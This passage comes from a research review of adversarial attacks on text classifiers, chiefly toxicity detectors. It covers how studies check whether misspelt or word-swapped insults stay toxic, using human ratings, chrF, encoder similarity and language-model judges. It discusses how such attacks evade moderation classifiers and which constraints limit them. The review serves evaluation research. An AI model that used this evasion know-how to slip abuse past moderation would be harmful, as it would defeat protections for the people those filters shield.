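Having the same person compare both versions of a comment largely cancels out differences between strict and lenient readers, so a study can detect a small loss of force with fewer people. Direct comparison therefore suits the question Le and colleagues asked about which of two programs does less damage. It also suits questions about exact meaning, because readers need to know the original meaning to judge whether it has changed.

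To find out whether an altered comment is toxic, researchers need readers who have not seen the original, as in Kurita and colleagues' study. This takes more readers, because two groups may differ in how easily they take offence. Assigning readers to versions at random prevents a systematic difference between the groups, and giving each reader some altered and some unaltered comments reduces the remaining noise.

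If a study shows the same person both versions on different days, someone who read the original first may recognise the altered version without deciphering it, because an unusual insult is easy to remember.

A study can also use the two methods in sequence. Readers first judge the altered comment alone and write down what they think it says. Then they see the original and say how the two differ. This order keeps the original from influencing their first answer, which the comparison can then help explain. If a reader called the comment harmless, what they wrote down shows whether they missed the insult or understood it and didn't mind.

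### Labels and scales

A yes-or-no question directly measures the share of altered comments that readers still consider toxic, but not any drop in how offensive they find them. Li and colleagues' 94.9% would therefore not distinguish a slight drop from a large one.

A rating scale can be used to detect that, often with fewer readers. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, ruling out an average loss of one point takes about 78 independent ratings per version, with the same error risks as before. This number is not directly comparable with 235, because losing one point on a scale is not equivalent to losing 5% of the labels.

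An average rating doesn't show how a change in toxicity is spread across comments. A drop of one point could mean that every comment became slightly milder, in which case nearly all of the classifier's mistakes may be genuine. It could also mean that a tenth of the comments lost all their toxicity and the rest lost none, so one in ten of the attack's apparent successes involves a comment that is no longer toxic. A large enough study would also find a tiny drop statistically significant, even if the comments were plainly still toxic.

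Researchers also have to choose a cut-off to turn ratings into the share of altered comments that readers still find toxic. They should choose it before they see the results, because afterwards they could raise or lower the share by counting "slightly toxic" as toxic or as harmless. They can avoid this problem by asking each reader for a yes-or-no label first and a severity rating second, which takes only a few more seconds per comment.

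## Automatic measures used in place of readers

An attack tries too many alterations of each text for a panel of readers to judge them all. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one attack queried the classifier an average of 77 times per film review, and another more than 3,000 times. Researchers therefore use software in place of readers, either as a constraint during the attack or as a filter afterwards. Some measures compare the altered text with the seed comment, others check its grammar or fluency, and only a few assess whether it is toxic.

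### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is quick to calculate, and a low limit on it stops an attack from garbling a comment completely. But it counts every edit the same, regardless of how much the edit changes the meaning. Deleting two letters turns "incompetent" into "competent", which reverses the insult.

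How much a limit allows also depends on the comment's length. Zhu and colleagues list a limit of fewer than 30 edits for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. "You're an idiot" has 15 characters, so this limit would allow replacing it with "Have a lovely day, everybody". DeepWordBug would never produce that replacement, but only because it works by misspelling words.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* argues that when an attack checks meaning with a model, the model can get the similarity wrong, and that attacks which rely on edit distance avoid this problem. A program always counts edits correctly, but the count has little to do with whether the insult is still there.

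### Shared character sequences

A related measure, chrF, counts how many short sequences of characters two texts have in common. Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed it for comparing a machine translation with a human one. When researchers apply it to an attack, the original text takes the place of the human translation. The formula is:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

P is the share of the altered text's sequences that also occur in the original, and R is the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the altered text. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. β, commonly 2, sets how much more R counts than P. Multiplying the result by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

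These are the results for three alterations of "You're incompetent", calculated with β = 2:

| Altered version | Edit distance | chrF | Still an insult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're incmopetent" | 2 | 69 | Yes |
| "You're competent" | 2 | 69 | No |
| "You're inept" | 7 | 44 | Yes |

Neither measure separates the misspelt insult from the compliment, and both give their worst score to a good synonym.

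Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested how well chrF agrees with human ratings. They altered 900 French sentences by replacing one, two or three words in each. The replacements were unrestricted in a third of the sentences, words with similar embeddings in another third, and misspellings in the rest, mostly made by swapping letters inside a word. Two people rated how close each altered sentence was in meaning to the original, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal and well formed). If they disagreed, a third person decided.

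The correlation between chrF and the human ratings was 0.586, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two older measures based mainly on whole words, METEOR and BLEU, reached 0.440 and 0.415. In English, chrF reached 0.497 and METEOR 0.478, but there people rated machine translations against human ones, so these results are weaker evidence about altered text.

Squaring 0.586 gives 0.34, so chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the French ratings. For the misspellings alone, the correlation was only 0.383. This is a poor result, since a character-based measure should handle misspellings best, but it may be partly because people rated most misspellings similarly, which leaves little variation to predict. One sentence about July 1969 scored only 54 after two letter swaps, though any French reader would recognize the intended words.

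Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. A threshold of 78 would therefore keep most of the good alterations in a similar sample, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many bad ones the threshold would also let through.

### Cosine and angular similarity

Embeddings are supposed to measure meaning instead of spelling. A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a list of numbers, or vector, much as GloVe does for single words. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction should have similar meanings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

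cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which presents an encoder that many attacks have used, converts the cosine into an angular similarity:

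angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

Both scales have a maximum of 1, but the same number can mean different things on each:

| Angle between vectors | Cosine similarity | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28.6° | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 36.9° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues list an angular threshold of 0.84 for ToxicTrap and a cosine threshold of 0.8 for TextBugger. ToxicTrap's threshold is equivalent to a cosine of 0.88, so it is stricter than TextBugger's by a wider margin than the difference between the listed numbers. They also list a cosine threshold of 0.9 for a third attack, but that attack uses a different encoder, and no formula can convert one encoder's scores into another's.

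The figure of 0.84 seems to have started as a programming error in TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. According to notes in the code of TextAttack, a software library that reproduces published attacks, TextFooler was supposed to require an angular similarity of at least 0.5, but its code left out the division by π. It therefore accepted angles up to 0.5 radians (28.6°), which is an angular similarity of 0.84. The error made the constraint much stricter, because the intended threshold would have allowed angles up to 90°. TextFooler's code also uses a threshold of 0.5 for the similarity of single words, according to the same notes, while its paper gives 0.7.

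### Why one word barely changes the score

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* points out that replacing one word affects the similarity score less as the text gets longer. To see why, suppose a simplified encoder averages the vectors of all the words in a comment, and these vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. Replacing one word in a comment of n words then gives a cosine of (n − 1) ÷ n, whatever the new word is. That is 0.80 for five words and 0.95 for 20. For 55 words, the average length of the toxic comments that Li and colleagues attacked, it is 0.98. An attack could replace the only insult in such a comment with an unrelated, harmless word and still pass a threshold of 0.88.

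Real encoders don't follow the simple formula exactly. *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) describes two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder. One averages the vectors of words and word pairs and passes the result through a further network. The other uses a transformer to relate the words to one another before averaging. In both versions, averaging still dilutes the influence of a single word.

Some attacks reduce the dilution by comparing only the words around each change. TextAttack's version of TextFooler uses a window of 15 words but skips the sentence check for shorter texts, so "You're an idiot" would not get one. It also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the meaning can drift in small steps, for example from "idiot" to "fool" to "joker" to "comedian".

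Automatic measures can also miss antonyms. TextFooler chooses its replacements using word vectors adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart, which should help with pairs like "incompetent" and "capable", but sentence encoders don't necessarily make that distinction. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives the example of "Two men are sitting down", which became "Two women are standing down" and still passed the similarity check.

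The paper measures the problem by running two kinds of attack under the same similarity constraint. One replaces words with synonyms to fool a classifier, and the other replaces at least three words with antonyms to see whether the similarity score stays high. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at every point compared. The paper concludes that most successes in ordinary attacks may be genuine classifier errors, but no reader checked the altered sentences. Some of the synonyms may have changed the meaning, and two antonyms can partly cancel out, as when "please those who love" became "displease those who hate".

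Respelt words pose a different problem, because an encoder learns from text in which most words have their usual spelling. Michel and colleagues note that the word-based translation models they attacked treated all unknown words alike. An encoder built that way would treat "idoit" like any other string missing from its training text. Encoders that split words into pieces do better, but misspellings can still cause errors in them, as they do in classifiers of the same design. A low similarity score could therefore mean that the insult is unreadable or only that the encoder handles the misspelling badly.

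Sentence encoders agree with people fairly well on ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues cite correlations with human judgments of 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.865 for a version of BERT on a standard set of sentence pairs. But those pairs were not chosen to fool a classifier, and people still have to decide where to set the threshold for altered text.

### Grammar and fluency

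Researchers often check grammar with LanguageTool, a free proofreading program. It combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences, and uses a language model to find commonly confused words. LanguageTool works well on the mistakes that word-replacement programs make. In 3,115 altered reviews, Morris and colleagues found 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the original reviews.

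But people who write abusive comments also break grammar rules. Zhu and colleagues' annotators could accept "ain't who u say u is" as natural, but a grammar checker would probably mark it as an error. Morris and colleagues also warn that LanguageTool performed poorly on reviews that were all in lower case.

In Zhu and colleagues' collection, filtering out texts with poor grammar did not make the collection seem more natural to people. Annotators judged 81.6% of a sample natural before the filter and 80.9% of another sample afterwards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 200 texts in each sample.

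Fluency checks use a language model to estimate how probable each word is in its context. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* used GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to reject any replacement less than about one-seventh as probable as the original word. This removes some nonsense, but it also favours common words over rare ones. A fluency check can therefore reject "stoopid" because the respelling is improbable, even though readers still recognise the insult. It can also accept "capable" in a sentence about the people running a city, although the word turns the insult into a compliment.

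Zhu and colleagues instead used an existing classifier trained to recognise acceptable English. Before further training, it identified only 63% of the altered texts that people considered natural. After training on 2,370 human-labelled texts, it identified 92%, and its F1 score rose from 70.5% to 88.9%. However, annotators judged about 80% of the raw altered texts natural, so if the test texts were similar, labelling every one of them natural would also have given an F1 score of about 89%.

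### Models that judge toxicity

A toxicity judge checks validity directly because it labels the altered text itself rather than measuring how far it is from the original. Zhu and colleagues used two judges and kept a text only if both labeled it toxic.

One automatic judge was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 and the one Zhu and colleagues taught with examples such as "Jesus walks blackguard". They prompted it to judge whether a new passage contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Its best accuracy was 76%, which is hard to assess because they don't report how many of the test texts were toxic. Always answering "toxic" would have been correct for about 88.5% of their raw collection, although such a judge would be useless as a filter.

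Some of Mistral's apparent errors may have come from the question it was asked. The human annotators used a broader definition, which covered even a non-explicit request for sex advice. A model asked whether such a request is rude could reasonably answer "no" and so disagree with the label.

The other judge was a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on about 2,600 human-labelled altered texts and tested it on another 611. The precision figures below are calculated from the published F1 and recall.

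| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 70.7% | 93.8% |
| Recall (share of toxic texts it called toxic) | 56.0% | 92.9% |
| Precision (share of its "toxic" verdicts that were right) | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| AUC | 75.2% | 82.5% |

AUC rose much less than F1. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Nearly all the improvement in F1 came from finding toxic texts that the classifier had previously missed, and the texts it labeled toxic were no more likely to be toxic than before. As with naturalness, the high F1 is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every text toxic would have given an F1 of 93.9% if 88.5% of the test texts were toxic.

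### When the judge has the same weaknesses as the target

An attack selects texts that the target classifier mislabels as harmless. If the automatic judge makes the same mistakes as the target, it will label those texts harmless too, and the researchers will discard them as no longer toxic. The results then omit the clearest evidence of the target's weakness. If the judge and the target are the same model, the judge rejects every successful attack and the target appears perfect.

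In an invented example, 100 altered comments fool the target, and readers find 90 of them toxic. Two automatic judges assess the same 100 comments, and neither labels a harmless comment toxic. The first misses a random tenth of the toxic comments, which gives an estimated still-toxic share of 81%. The second shares many of the target's weaknesses and misses 60% of the toxic comments, which gives an estimate of 36%.

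Zhu and colleagues tried their altered comments on new classifiers because alterations that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. That is probably true, but it also applies to the RoBERTa model they used as a judge. The judge and the three classifiers they originally attacked all belong to the BERT family. Before the extra training, the judge missed 44% of the altered texts that people called toxic. Differences in the definition of toxicity may explain some of those misses, but weaknesses the judge shares with the classifiers probably explain some too.

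The judge's extra training used labels from people, and its misses fell from 44% to 7%. A judge trained on altered texts that readers called toxic can learn to recognise alterations that fool the target. This supports using the judge on alterations like those in its training data, but the test texts came from the same set of attacks, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. Even familiar kinds can remain difficult. After its training, the classifier in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* still misclassified 35% of texts with changes to spacing and syllable structure.

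Training one judge on human data also doesn't help if another judge can reject texts that the first accepts. A text had to pass both judges, and one of them, Mistral, was given only five labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues had people check samples from before and after this step, and the results imply that roughly three-quarters of the texts the two judges rejected were toxic. The samples were small, so the true share could plausibly be 15 percentage points higher or lower, but the filter clearly discarded many valid examples.

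Researchers can measure an automatic judge's errors by having people read a random sample of the texts it rejected as well as those it accepted. Checking only the accepted texts shows how many harmless comments got through, but not how many real classifier errors the judge rejected.

### Current language models as judges

Newer language models are much better than Mistral-7B, and their training data probably contains more misspelt insults than any annotator has read. The most relevant recent comparison is *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which covers toxic texts in nine languages that systems had rewritten to be less toxic. GPT-4.1-mini's toxicity judgements agreed well with human ratings in all nine. A dedicated toxicity classifier beat the language models only in Chinese and agreed poorly with people in the other languages. But those rewrites were meant to remove the toxicity rather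 than hide it from a classifier.

When labelling ordinary online slang, a language model can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three games researchers labelled 100 messages from live-stream chats without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.53 between the model and each person and 0.55 between pairs of people. However, nobody had altered these messages to fool a classifier, and agreement of 0.55 between people is a fairly easy standard to match.

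*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested language models as judges of edited text, using restaurant reviews rather than toxic text. The task was to decide whether the original and edited reviews expressed the same opinion on points such as food and service. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of 529 pairs, about as often as a single annotator agreed with the others. Qwen3-32B agreed less often, on 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it flagged changes that people had not.

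The study then used the models to filter the edits. The filter rejected 84% of the edits that people had judged failures, but also half of those they had judged successful, partly because it checked for fluency and other changes in meaning as well. Such a filter would produce a clean collection of altered comments but a misleading estimate of how many were still toxic.

Models that do well on ordinary text may not do well on altered text. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) tested language models on rewriting toxic Chinese sentences politely. They did much worse when the sentences contained emoji or sound-alike characters, and models that had performed about equally on normal sentences differed widely on these. Although rewriting is harder than labelling, a model that can't work out what a sentence says can't be relied on to judge whether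 it is toxic.

None of these studies compares a current model's verdicts with readers' toxicity labels on comments altered to fool a classifier. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4, on misspelt text, but the task was to say which of two answers a response supported. Its researchers assumed that the original labels still applied after the misspellings and acknowledge that they did not check each text. If a model changed its verdict, it may have misread the text, or the misspellings may have made the text unclear.

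## What happens to attack success when meaning must be preserved

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how strict its constraints are. Several teams have asked readers how strict the constraints need to be, or had readers check the altered texts that the usual settings allow. These studies mainly used film and service reviews rather than toxic comments. Most of the classifiers they attacked labeled reviews as positive or negative, and nearly all the attacks replaced whole words, so the results are only indirect evidence about insults.

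### Similar text or the same meaning?

Morris and colleagues argue that asking people how similar two sentences are makes attacks that replace a few words look better than they are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. Someone might reasonably rate "You're an idiot" and "You're no idiot" as very similar, but would say no if asked whether the change preserves the meaning. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form for rating similarity, with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

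Morris and colleagues instead showed workers both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The researchers required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree").

The TextFooler attack replaces the words that most influence the classifier, one after another. GeneticAttack keeps a pool of altered versions and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. For each attack and each collection of reviews, ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. The ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler, close to "not sure", and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one successful TextFooler attack, the description of a film changed from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive, which fits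 the new text.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had reported a much better result. Two judges labelled each altered sentence as similar to the original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues' rating for TextFooler on the same collection of reviews was 3.37, which converts to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

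The wording of the question probably explains part of this gap, but the studies also used different judges and texts. The original judges were university-educated volunteers who had passed a test, while Morris and colleagues used crowd workers and pointed out every change. The two studies' altered texts had also fooled different classifiers. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to ask both questions about the same texts.

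Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suggest that people may also rate two long documents as similar because they don't bother to look for the few words that differ. Highlighting the changes solves that problem, but it also draws attention to differences an ordinary reader might pass over.

The judges in the original TextFooler study also labelled the reviews without being told which ones the program had altered. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. So a program can change a review enough that readers doubt its meaning survived but can still tell its overall opinion.

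### Setting thresholds by what readers accept

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would satisfy readers. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words. TextFooler's code required only 0.5.

With that threshold in place, the researchers generated altered texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people judge 100 texts from each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted. It searched for altered texts as TextFooler did but rejected far more of them.

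They ran both attacks against BERT classifiers on three review datasets and two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. For each pair, the classifiers labeled whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Texts | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
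| Yelp service reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Attack success fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Average meaning ratings rose to about 4, although the Yelp reviews fell slightly short. Some texts must have scored below the average, so they may not have preserved their meaning.

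To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are TFAdjusted's success rates:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

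(The paper gives MNLI's starting figure as 14.8% in one table and 14.3% in another.)

The grammar check changed success by less than two percentage points, so nearly all of the fall came from the two similarity thresholds, especially the one for words. Without the word threshold, success on IMDB reviews rose to 87.1%, slightly above TextFooler's original rate, even though every altered review still had to pass the strict sentence threshold. This fits the earlier point that replacing a few words barely changes the similarity score of a long text. But readers did not rate the texts from these extra runs, so nobody knows how many of the additional successes were valid.

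### An advantage that came from looser rules

Success rates can also mislead when researchers compare attacks. GeneticAttack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, so TextFooler's higher published rate may come from having more words to choose from rather than from being better at finding altered texts.

Morris and colleagues checked this by running both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and GeneticAttack's 95.0%. Under the strict constraints, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. TextFooler's apparent advantage in success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. Its search was much more efficient, however, as GeneticAttack's made over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

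The difference between 10.6% and 12.0% is small enough to be due to chance. The constraints mattered far more than the search method, so comparing two attacks on a toxicity classifier means little unless both had to satisfy the same constraints.

### False synonyms

Word-replacement attacks often change the meaning of a text, partly because few of the words they choose are synonyms in context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked how often PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "mannequin" replaces the insult "dummy".

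Chiang and Lee analysed 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a topic classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms that matched the original word's meaning in context, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different meaning of the word. Most of the rest were other forms of the original word, such as a different tense.

Attacks that use word vectors or BERT had even fewer true synonyms to choose from. Chiang and Lee took 30 candidates for each replaced word and counted how many were synonyms for the sense in which the word was used. The word vectors that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 such synonyms, and BERT supplied 0.08 when filling in a blank left by the word. Usually, more than 27 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

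These counts depend on software that guesses the sense of each word and makes mistakes. A replacement can also preserve a text's label without being a WordNet synonym. So while the counts explain why the attacks often change the meaning, they don't show how many altered texts are invalid.

Similarity thresholds can remove antonyms, but they are much less reliable at removing synonyms of the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Word similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a synonym such as "commend" is.

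A stricter threshold therefore favours changes of grammatical form over true synonyms. Chiang and Lee noticed many such changes in TFAdjusted's output, and Morris and colleagues' opening example turns "Skip the film" into "Skip the films". The grammar checker meant to catch ungrammatical changes often misses them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, it found 0.97 errors per item.

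This weakness matters less for toxic comments, since an ungrammatical insult is still an insult.

### What readers made of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested validity more directly. Across nine word-replacement attacks, 71.86% of altered reviews kept the expected label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered ones. The 378 participants judged texts of at most 50 words, and all the altered ones had fooled a classifier.

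Participants also said whether each review seemed to have been altered by a computer. In a separate part of the questionnaire, they saw altered reviews next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 whether the meaning had survived.

| Attack | Expected label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
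| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

According to the paper's text, the first four attacks in this table did not differ significantly from the unaltered reviews, and the other five did. The symbols in the paper's own table indicate the reverse, but the text agrees with the percentages.

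The attacks differed so much that the overall figure of 71.86% describes few of them well. With TextFooler, readers recovered the label almost as often as for unaltered reviews, even though they had doubts about the text's meaning. With BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, they did little better than chance. Readers suspected text from these two attacks less often than text from most of the others, so a text can read comparatively well even when it no longer conveys its original opinion.

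The figures probably overstate how well the altered reviews kept their meaning, because with only two labels, a reader who can't tell what a damaged review means will still guess correctly half the time. If every damaged review left readers guessing, the 71.86% would mean that only about 56% of the altered reviews were as clear as unaltered ones. If the damaged reviews instead conveyed the opposite opinion just as clearly, the share would be about 78%. The true share may lie between the two.

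The sample may also have contained a larger share of heavily altered texts than an attack would normally produce, because Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words where the attack allowed it. They found no correlation between the number of changed words and validity, so this may not have mattered much. Validity also hardly varied with the participants' command of English.

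### Can people do better than programs?

If valid alterations exist but programs are poor at finding them, people might do better. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) had 43 crowd workers alter IMDB film reviews by replacing single words. The workers saw the classifier's output after each attempt and had to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of each altered review.

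The last column below multiplies the two published figures to estimate a corrected success rate.

| Who altered the reviews | Fooled the classifier | Kept the original sentiment, of those that fooled it | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

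People were less successful than the best programs and preserved the sentiment less often than any of them. Readers found the valid texts from people and programs about equally natural. The workers needed far fewer attempts, averaging 10.9 queries per valid success compared with 515 for TextFooler, and might have improved with more. The interface also highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier. In a film review those words often carry the opinion, so the highlighting may have encouraged people to replace the words they needed to keep.

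Among the workers' altered reviews, 90% of those that failed to fool the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of those that fooled it. The programs showed the same pattern. This is direct evidence that invalid texts are overrepresented among those that get past a classifier.

The corrected rates are approximate. Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, which probably raised the share of texts that seemed to keep their sentiment. Even so, TextFooler's 92% is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all its successes are invalid.

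An attack can change a sentence's meaning without changing the label readers give the whole text. In a review calling a film one of the "dullest" ever, TextFooler replaced that word with "neatest", which nearly reversed the sentence's meaning. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating, presumably because the rest of it was so negative.

### Testing the inference to inflation

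In Morris and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler's success rate fell by about 70 to 90 percentage points under strict constraints. This drop would measure the rate of invalid successes only if the constraints rejected every invalid text and accepted every valid one.

Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds also reject valid replacements. In their survey, people were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity scores, but they also accepted some that scored below Morris and colleagues' thresholds. This is almost unavoidable when researchers set a threshold where the average answer reaches "agree", because the average just below it will be only slightly lower, and many of the individual replacements there will be valid.

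The drop in success rate under strict constraints can overstate how many of an attack's successes were invalid. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack with loose constraints fools the classifier on 90 of 100 reviews, and readers give 70 of those 90 altered reviews their original label. Counting only those 70 gives a corrected success rate of 70%. With strict constraints, the attack succeeds on only 10 reviews, and all 10 altered versions are valid. The success rate falls by 80 percentage points, although only 20 of the original successes were invalid. The strict rate is therefore a cautious lower estimate of what the attack can do.

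The criterion for preserving meaning matters as much as the threshold. Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successes of four attacks did not preserve meaning, an even more severe conclusion than Morris and colleagues reached. They asked people about individual replacements and counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. People accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements when shown them in context. If each replacement is independent, a text has about a 6% chance of passing with two replacements and about a 1% chance with three.

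That calculation is reasonable if the whole meaning has to survive, but a single bad replacement doesn't necessarily change a label. BAE did worst in Hauser and colleagues' survey, where people accepted only 3% of its replacements. Yet when Mozes and colleagues had readers judge sentiment, they thought 82% of the reviews where BAE's attack succeeded had kept theirs.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a third low figure. The researchers applied 14 attack methods to a set of standard language tests and collected the best results. They discarded around 90% of the automatically altered texts because, according to the paper's summary, these changed the original meaning or misled annotators. Success rates fell below 11% after this filtering. TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.38% to 8.97%.

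Readers rejected only some of the 90% of texts that were discarded. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all the texts, either because the texts did not also fool other classifiers or because too many words had changed. A text that fools only one classifier can still be a valid example of that classifier's error. Of the texts that people read, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed too much and 20% to 30% because their label had changed. Readers therefore accepted roughly 30% to 50% of what they saw.

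Even that was a demanding test, since at least four of five annotators had to agree on the original label. Annotators qualified by getting 85% of practice examples right. If five people each agreed with the dataset 85% of the time, independently of one another, about 16% of unaltered texts would fail the same test.

Reported success rates are therefore inflated, by amounts that vary widely with the attack and the criterion. Most successes of most word-replacement attacks don't count if the text must keep its exact meaning. If it only has to keep its label, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews still count, but many of BAE's and CLARE's on short reviews don't.

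### From reviews to toxic comments

The effects of question wording and loose constraints should apply to any classifier, and so should the tendency of successful attacks to change the label.

These percentages don't carry over to other texts, partly because of text length. In Mozes and colleagues' study, BAE's altered reviews kept their sentiment 82% of the time, but in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers gave the expected label to only 55.4% of BAE's texts. The studies differed in other ways too, but Mozes and colleagues used IMDB reviews, which average about 215 words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' texts had 50 at most. Comments whose toxicity depends on a single insult probably lose their meaning as easily as the short reviews, or more easily.

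The same amount of damage could also lower the share of correct labels more for toxic comments than for reviews. Readers who can't understand a damaged review have to guess between positive and negative, and half of those guesses will match the original label, but readers confused by a damaged insult will probably call it harmless.

Strict meaning thresholds may reject even more valid texts when the label is "toxic", because a text can stay toxic when one insult replaces another. A minimum word similarity of 0.9 would probably rule out replacing "idiot" with "liar", and perhaps even with "fool".

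Respelling is the largest gap, because Morris, Dyrmishi, Hauser, Mozes and their colleagues tested only word replacements, as did Chiang and Lee. Tightening the threshold would also be hard to apply to respellings, because word vectors of this sort cover a fixed list of words that is unlikely to include "idiiot".

Only Wang and colleagues included misspellings, which they made with TextBugger and tested on film reviews and other general texts. They judged TextBugger the most effective and valid of the attacks they compared. On all five tasks, before any filtering by readers, annotators agreed about its texts at least as much as about those of any other attack. On film reviews, their agreement beyond chance was 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.20 for TextFooler (1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that readers find a misspelt word less confusing than a badly chosen one, so attack success may not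 fall as steeply for respelt insults as it did for word replacement.

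## How many "successful" toxic examples are still toxic

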